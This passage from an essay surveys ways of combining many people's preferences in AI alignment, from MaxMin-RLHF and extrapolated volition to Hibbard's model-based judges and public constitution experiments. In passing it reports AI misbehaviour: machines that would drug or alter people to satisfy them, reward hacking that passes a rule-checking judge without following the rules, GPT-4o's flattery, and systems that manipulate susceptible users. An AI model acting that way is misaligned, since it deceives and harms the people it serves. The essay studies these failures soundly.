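A system that maximises the total will choose north, at Cara's expense. One that makes the worst result as good as possible will choose south, and Ann and Bob will give up most of what they could have had. One that maximises the total but sets a floor, for example that nobody may lose more than 2 points, will choose east.

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, uses the second approach to train language models, and Hibbard's 2005 rule is similar. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that people can manipulate this approach too. Under such a rule, people can gain by seeming worse off than they are. If Ann pretends that she would lose 5 points on the southern path, the system will switch to the eastern one, and she will gain 6 points instead of 1. The rule is also unreliable in a large population, because the lowest reading among millions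 of people may well come from a broken sensor. Applying it to the averages of large groups would help, but would hide anyone much worse off than the rest of their group.

Wojtowicz and colleagues develop the third approach. They prove that maximising the total with a floor is the same as maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The floor therefore supplies some of the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Raising it as far as possible produces the second approach, so a designer can choose any point between the two.

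On the chatbot data, maximizing total benefit, RLHF and a random dictatorship each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers by tossing a coin. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum benefit protected these people but lowered the average benefit, and higher minimums lowered it more. Most of that loss came from accommodating a small number of people.

Some floors require no comparison between people, an advantage that deserves more attention. Whether Cara is worse off than today does not depend on her scale, because a doubled loss is still a loss. The same is true of another rule the researchers tested, that nobody may lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained. A floor of −2 points, however, does depend on each person's scale. Designers must also still choose the starting point, and a promise not to make people worse off does little to protect those who are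 badly off today.

| Design | What it must compare between people | How a person could gain by lying | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Gains and losses | Claim to feel strongly | A few people suffer badly |
| Best result for the worst-off | How well off each person is | Claim to be miserable | One person, or one sensor, decides everything |
| Highest total with a floor | Gains and losses, though some floors need no comparison | Claim to fall below the floor | A few people block large gains for the rest |
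| Random dictatorship | Nothing | They could not | Slight preferences override serious needs |
| Separate systems | Nothing, until the systems affect one another | Depends on how the systems settle conflicts | People harm others who have no say |

### A separate system for each person

The last design avoids many disagreements by giving each person or group their own AI system. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up. Halpern and colleagues describe how developers can personalize a system without training a new model for everyone. Developers learn a small set of common tastes from all users, then use a few comparisons to estimate how a particular person combines them. In a less individual version, developers train several models for different parts of the population. People then choose a model, or one is picked at random so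 that minority tastes keep appearing.

This is probably the best solution for a chatbot's tone or the length of its answers. Halpern and colleagues report concerns that it could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, and say that some researchers therefore want to limit how far it goes. It also helps a system single out users it can manipulate, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

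Personal systems cannot settle a choice that everyone has to share, such as an airport's flight path. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a national government, which would in effect divide the country if it adopted two systems with different aims.

Systems that serve their own users faithfully can harm people collectively. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a navigation assistant that tries to save them time by sending them down the same quiet street. The street jams, the drivers arrive late, and the families who live there, who don't use the assistants, get the noise and fumes. The assistants could negotiate, but they would need rules to settle whose time counts, how to compare it with a child's sleep, and what to do about assistants that exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that AI systems with different goals could come into conflict, and think it may be best to avoid building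 such systems where possible.

### The case for social choice theory

Economists, philosophers and political scientists have studied these problems for decades as *social choice theory*. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use this research instead of repeating old mistakes. They expect the resulting system to be fairer because it would take account of more people, more accurate because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important, and easier for the public to accept.

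They propose adding an explicit aggregation rule to RLHF in one of two places. In the first version, a jury ranks each set of answers, a voting rule combines the jurors' rankings, and developers train the reward model on the result. In the second, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then simulate and combine the ratings of a representative sample of the public. The second version could correct for unequal access to devices, but it depends on accurate predictions about people who may never have given feedback. A system that predicts Cara's opinion from her age and address may attribute her neighbours' views to her.

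Conitzer and colleagues see a related danger in correcting people's answers for bias and error. Someone who controls the corrections could use them to remove inconvenient opinions.

Critics doubt that better rules can solve the underlying problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the idea that an AI system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences, and more generally that preferences are the basis of alignment. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views cannot replace moral judgement and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight. The choices in this section support their argument. For example, a designer who sets a floor at today's level of welfare has made a moral judgement about the status quo, even if the rest of the procedure is a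 vote.

This is a strong objection to the hope that pooled signals will save designers from making moral choices. It is weaker against Conitzer and colleagues, who list many of the same choices as unresolved questions and want developers to make them openly. Arrow's theorem does not determine which condition to give up, but a designer who knows the theorem will at least realise that the software violates one.

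Bachmann and colleagues also favour social choice theory, but they do not think it covers everything democracy requires. They want people to have a say at every stage of development, beginning with whether to build the system at all. Ratings and heart rates are collected too late to inform that first decision. The data can show which flight path Cara dislikes least, but not that she would rather the airport had never let a machine decide.

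## Considered judgement in place of raw feedback

A perfect poll can still produce a bad instruction if people's answers rest on a false belief. Suppose 80% of a town's residents want to cut down its old trees because they believe the trees cause an illness that really comes from the water supply. Even if everyone answers honestly, the AI system interprets every answer correctly, and the aggregation rule is sound, the system will cut down the trees and people will keep falling ill.

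The fifth claim, that a system ought to pursue people's combined preferences, fails here because the preference rests on a mistake. It can also fail when people want to harm someone or have adapted to having too little. Some researchers want people's preferences corrected before a system acts on them. Others think preferences are the wrong target and want people to agree on rules instead.

### What Fred would want if he knew more

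Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his *volition*. An AI system that gave Fred box A would do what he asked but would not help him get the diamond.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent system start with the volition of humanity as its aim, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people they wish they were. In outline, the system would:

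1. model each person's mind in as much detail as necessary;
2. predict how their wishes would change if they learned more, thought for longer and matured in one another's company;
3. estimate how far to trust each prediction;
4. act where the predicted wishes of many people agree.

Three quantities determine how far to trust a prediction:

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the wish is | Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
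| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | Fred would refuse a banana, but complain if he didn't get one |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to Fred today | Fred would need years of education to see the point |

Agreement would depend on the strength of people's wishes as well as the number of people who share them. A weak, muddled wish shared by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would stop or call a programmer.

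The system would first work out what should replace it. Yudkowsky did not trust any programmer to get the moral principles right at the first attempt, so he wanted people's predicted wishes to be able to rewrite the whole system. This is also why he pooled everyone's wishes instead of giving each person their own system. A pooled system could later split up, but separate systems would have no way to change the rules between them.

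### The same books in a different order

The diamond is an easy case because one fact settles it. Most moral questions are harder. Suppose Nora reads a book about the suffering of farm animals and another about the decline of farming towns. If she reads the animal book first, she becomes a vegetarian and reads the other one sceptically. If she reads them in the opposite order, she sides with the farmers. She ends up with the same information either way, but whoever chose the order would be choosing her volition. There may therefore be no fact about what she would want if she knew more.

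Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He thought different starting programs might settle on different final programs, each the best by its own standard, and that this would be tolerable if life under any of them was good. Where people's futures are unpredictable, he wanted the system to leave their options open. That works for Nora's diet, but a system that has to set farming policy this year cannot wait for her to decide.

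People may also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would, even on reflection, vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights, because he expected that at least three of every ten rights he wrote would be wrong. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", who might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he thought that any good future would contain something that horrifies people today, much as the United States of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. The judge would have to decide whether horror at the outcome was justified.

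Another question is whether anyone should act on Fred's behalf against his word. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) repeats the story almost word for word, except that Fred wants to marry Susie because of an attraction he hopes to outgrow. The same reasoning implies that Fred doesn't really want to marry her, a conclusion few people would accept from a machine.

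Yudkowsky thought a friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, since people are bad at predicting one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He did not apply this limit to the AI, because a machine that granted any wish could do far more damage by obeying. He also guessed that the system would do harm by arguing with people or showing them its reasoning. But if Fred could not see why the system had overruled him, he would find it very hard to show that it was wrong.

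### A summary of what people think now

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted to stay closer to people's present values. He says that if Fred wants to kill Steve and marry Susie, that is Fred's volition in the ordinary sense of the word. His proposal treats each person as having a set of goals and beliefs, which may contradict one another. The system looks for one new set that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the sets people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs.

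Applied to the town with the trees, the method might compare two candidates that are equally consistent and compact:

| Candidate | Average similarity to residents' views | Support from evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cut down the trees to stop the illness | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Clean the water and keep the trees | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the two columns count equally, the second candidate wins by 0.7 to 0.45. If similarity makes up more than about 73% of the score, the system fells the trees. Goertzel acknowledges that the method has many such settings. He considers them an advantage and expects different groups to argue for different ones. He suspects that Yudkowsky's proposal would have just as many if anyone specified it precisely, so that a weight in the program could determine whether it concludes that Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

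Goertzel also ran experiments in which a reasoning program repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs one belief at a time. The program sometimes ended up with a set very far from the original, even when a consistent set existed close by. People's minds are not lists of propositions, but the result suggests that a long series of sensible corrections during reflection can lead a person to beliefs they would not recognise as their own.

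He also objects that people grow by discovering their own mistakes. If a machine works out that Fred will stop loving Susie and arranges the world accordingly, Fred loses the chance to find this out for himself. Goertzel's system would instead summarise humanity as it is and change as people change.

Goertzel admits that it would probably take over more of people's faults. He suggests counting only the views people hold in a reflective mood, which would exclude rage but not a prejudice that someone holds calmly. A reader pointed out under the original post that the four criteria also omit how much each goal matters to the person who holds it. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel renamed the idea in 2012 because people took "aggregation" to mean averaging, and he described it as a creative blend of different values. This did not solve the problem of choosing between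 blends.

### Judges who cannot be drugged

In 2012, Hibbard admitted that his earlier machines would alter people to make them easier to satisfy, and he introduced a replacement design the same year. It builds on *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), which proposed scoring an agent by what its learned model implies about the world instead of by its raw observations. A machine scored on whether people are well, rather than on whether its camera shows smiles, has a reason to keep the camera clear, because a blocked view would leave it less sure how people are.

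That protects the measurement but not the people. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a machine seeking approval could still drug them. His solution, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), is to have every possible future judged by models of people as they are before the machine starts to act.

1. A first system only learns. Many separate AI agents of roughly human ability talk with people, while the first system observes and builds a model of the world that includes everyone's values.
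2. A second system, which can act, takes over this model. For each future it is considering, it gives the model of each present person an interactive tour and asks for a rating from 0 to 1.
3. It adjusts the ratings so that an improvement counts for more when someone's rating is low, and averages them.
4. It chooses the actions that lead to the highest total over time, with distant years counting almost as much as near ones.

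The value of a future is therefore:

value = average over everyone alive at the start of f(rating by that person's present self)

The function f rises steeply at first and then flattens. If f were the square root, raising one person from 0.04 to 0.16 would add as much as raising another from 0.64 to 1. Only people alive at the start count, so the machine can't raise the total by creating new people who are easy to please.

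With invented ratings, the difference from the earlier designs looks like this:

| Future | Average rating by people as they would then be | Average rating by people as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| A drug keeps everyone content | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Everyone has better health care | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A machine that relied on the first column would choose the drug, but Hibbard's machine uses the second, which its later actions cannot change. The rule is also less rigid than one that scores each evening by a person's present tastes. Maya dislikes violin practice now, but she might give a high rating to a whole future in which she plays well and loves it.

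The design learns values from examples because human values are complex and hard to specify, as Muehlhauser and Helm argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). Hibbard compares this approach to machine translation, which improved when programs learned from large samples of real language instead of rules written by linguists. A model of a person can rate vast numbers of futures that the real person would never think to mention.

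Hibbard proves that the first system will report its model accurately and take no other action, since it does not predict the effects of its report. He has no such proof for the second system, and he lists several weaknesses: the judges see a future without living in it, real people's values may not fit on a single scale, and nobody knows how to run the calculation on a practical computer.

Updating the judges is the hardest of these problems. If the machine keeps the original judges, people born later never have a say, and everyone else must live by the original judges' old opinions. If it replaces them regularly, it keeps up with people's opinions, but its own actions will have influenced the new judges. Hibbard favours regular updates and acknowledges this risk. The proofs that such an agent would protect its own aim do not cover an aim that its designers have programmed to change.

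Every modelled rating will also be slightly wrong, so a machine that picks the highest-rated of billions of futures will tend to pick one that the models overrate, perhaps because it looks good on a short tour. This weakens Hibbard's argument that the machine would never cause human extinction because every sane person would rate extinction close to zero. The argument holds only if the machine foresees the extinction and the modelled people notice it.

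Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, notes that the design closely matches Russell's later proposal for machines that start out uncertain of what people want. He calls the curve that favours the worst-off "a hack", but doubts that theory offers a good alternative.

### What a ranking leaves out

All these designs still try to maximize something that people want, now or on reflection. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that this is a mistake even when only one person's wants are involved.

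Their central point is that people construct preferences from values and reasons. Two editors may both prefer paper A to paper B, one because it is more original and the other because it is clearer. Their choices look the same until they judge a paper that is original but unclear. A system that recorded only their ranking of A and B could not predict how either editor would judge the new paper.

Sometimes a person's values do not rank their options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they risk severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. They may have no preference between the two, yet not regard them as equal. If they did, a €1,000 bonus for moving would make them choose to move, and for many people it would not. A single score has to place one option above the other or make them exactly equal, so a system that maximises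 the score may push the person towards a choice they have not made.

Many AI researchers have assumed that a rational agent cannot have such gaps, because others could exploit it. Suppose the person holds an offer to move with the bonus. They swap it for staying, since they don't prefer either. They then swap staying for an offer to move without the bonus, for the same reason, and have lost €1,000. But the person can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option they have already turned down, which would lead them to refuse the second swap. If rational agents can have gaps, Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's scores loses the premise that everyone has a complete ranking.

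Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think developers misdescribe the feedback they collect. A contractor who says one answer is less harmful than another is applying a standard the company supplied, and may personally enjoy the harmful answer more. The total of such judgements doesn't measure welfare or what people think best overall. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but still accept that the writers should be able to refuse. If most raters don't notice a slur against a minority, their pooled judgement will be that it is harmless.

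### Rules for a job

Their alternative is to give each AI system standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. It need not work out how much every pedestrian wants to cross. A general assistant should act as a good human assistant would: admit uncertainty about what the user wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, leave room for the user's values to develop, and refuse to harm other people. It would still learn the user's preferences, but as information it needs for the job.

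The people a system affects would negotiate these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on *contractualism*, a family of theories in which rules are right if people could fairly agree to them. Some versions give each person a veto over rules they could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people with different values to agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. They also doubt that any company or government would build a machine that served all of humanity impartially, and they fear that trying would concentrate power. They prefer many limited systems, each with its own rules.

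People may still disagree. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can then run its own system. For other cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the rules that people *would* agree to, and hope that everyone will at least accept minimum safety standards.

### A reply on behalf of preferences

A defender of preferences can ask how anyone would know what people would agree to. That depends on what each person wants and what they would give up to get it. Working out what people would agree to therefore requires the same kind of prediction as Yudkowsky's extrapolation, and Nora might accept different rules depending on which book she read first.

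The defender can also use a richer idea of preference. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) define the "will of humanity" as everyone's final, deliberate judgements about all possible futures. A person's judgement of a future can take account of broken promises, unfair procedures and harm to strangers. On this definition, wanting a chatbot to respect copyright is itself a preference, and it outranks the wish to read the stories. But they leave open how to combine these judgements, so the difficulties of aggregation remain.

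A system must still act when people's rankings are incomplete. An airport must use some flight path even if nobody can say how quiet mornings compare with cheap travel. Negotiated rules can also be unjust. Many societies have had widely accepted norms that oppressed women or minorities, and the preferences of the oppressed were a good reason to change those norms.

This reply shows that no design can do without preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not deny this, since they treat preferences as evidence about values. The remaining disagreement is about whether a system should *maximise* them. For a system with a definite job, the case for rules looks stronger, because people can read the rules, and a mistake in one rule does not become the goal of everything the system does. The case is weaker for decisions that affect everyone and on which people disagree, because somebody still has to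 weigh one person's loss against another's.

### A thousand people and a written constitution

AI companies have already tried asking the public about rules for AI. OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* describes a grant programme announced in 2023 that chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The teams struggled to recruit people with poor access to technology and to combine diverse views into one coherent result. OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into how it trains its models.

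The best-known early experiment is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group. It used a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model's judgements then replace many of the human comparisons used in RLHF. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults used an online platform to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

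The voters fell into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept statements that both groups supported. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

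Requiring support from both groups is an aggregation rule that works much like a veto. For example, participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so the constitution took neither side. The method identified where people agreed but left the model to settle their disagreements in some other way. The researchers also had to remove duplicates and reword statements for training, which gave them some influence over the result.

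In a 2025 OpenAI survey, more than 1,000 people in various countries ranked possible replies to contentious questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these with the rankings implied by its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, the company drafted possible changes to the document, and its staff decided which to adopt. They clarified parts of it, rejected a request to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and postponed allowing erotica for adults.

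| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 American adults | More than 1,000 people in several countries |
| What they did | Proposed rules and voted on them | Ranked answers and gave reasons |
| What changed | The principles used to train an experimental model | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Who settled conflicts | Nobody, since divisive rules dropped out | OpenAI's staff |

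Neither exercise gave the public a say at every stage of development. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to have that say, including in choosing and labelling data, designing the model and deciding what training rewards. They say a small number of people currently make most of these decisions.

### Asking rarely instead of measuring constantly

A consultation every year or two gives people time to learn the facts and hear objections. In the town with the trees, a doctor could explain where the illness comes from before anyone voted. The consultation produces a text that people can read, quote and challenge, unlike the internal settings of a reward model. Using this text in place of raw feedback also removes the direct incentive to win users over, because a thumbs-up no longer raises the reward. Reward hacking remains possible, because if another model judges whether an answer follows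 the rules, training may teach the system to write answers that pass without following them. And people who discuss politics with a chatbot all year will come to the consultation with opinions the chatbot helped to form.

Such a text leaves out much of what people want. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share of a population that supports a rule to within about three percentage points, so the small number of participants is not the main problem. But a group that makes up 0.5% of the population would have about five members in the sample, and they might not think to mention a harm that only they suffer. Toddlers and animals, whose distress a sensor might register, could not take part. A written rule also has to be interpreted in cases its authors did not foresee, which was Hibbard's objection to governing machines by laws.

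Deliberation can also be too slow. GPT-4o's flattery spread to its users within days, and a yearly assembly would have met long after the damage. Continuous signals are well suited to detecting such problems quickly, even where they are a poor guide to what the system should aim at. A developer could let people deliberate about the rules, use signals to adjust details the rules leave open, such as the length of an answer or the temperature of an office, and treat a sudden change in complaints as a reason to call the assembly early.
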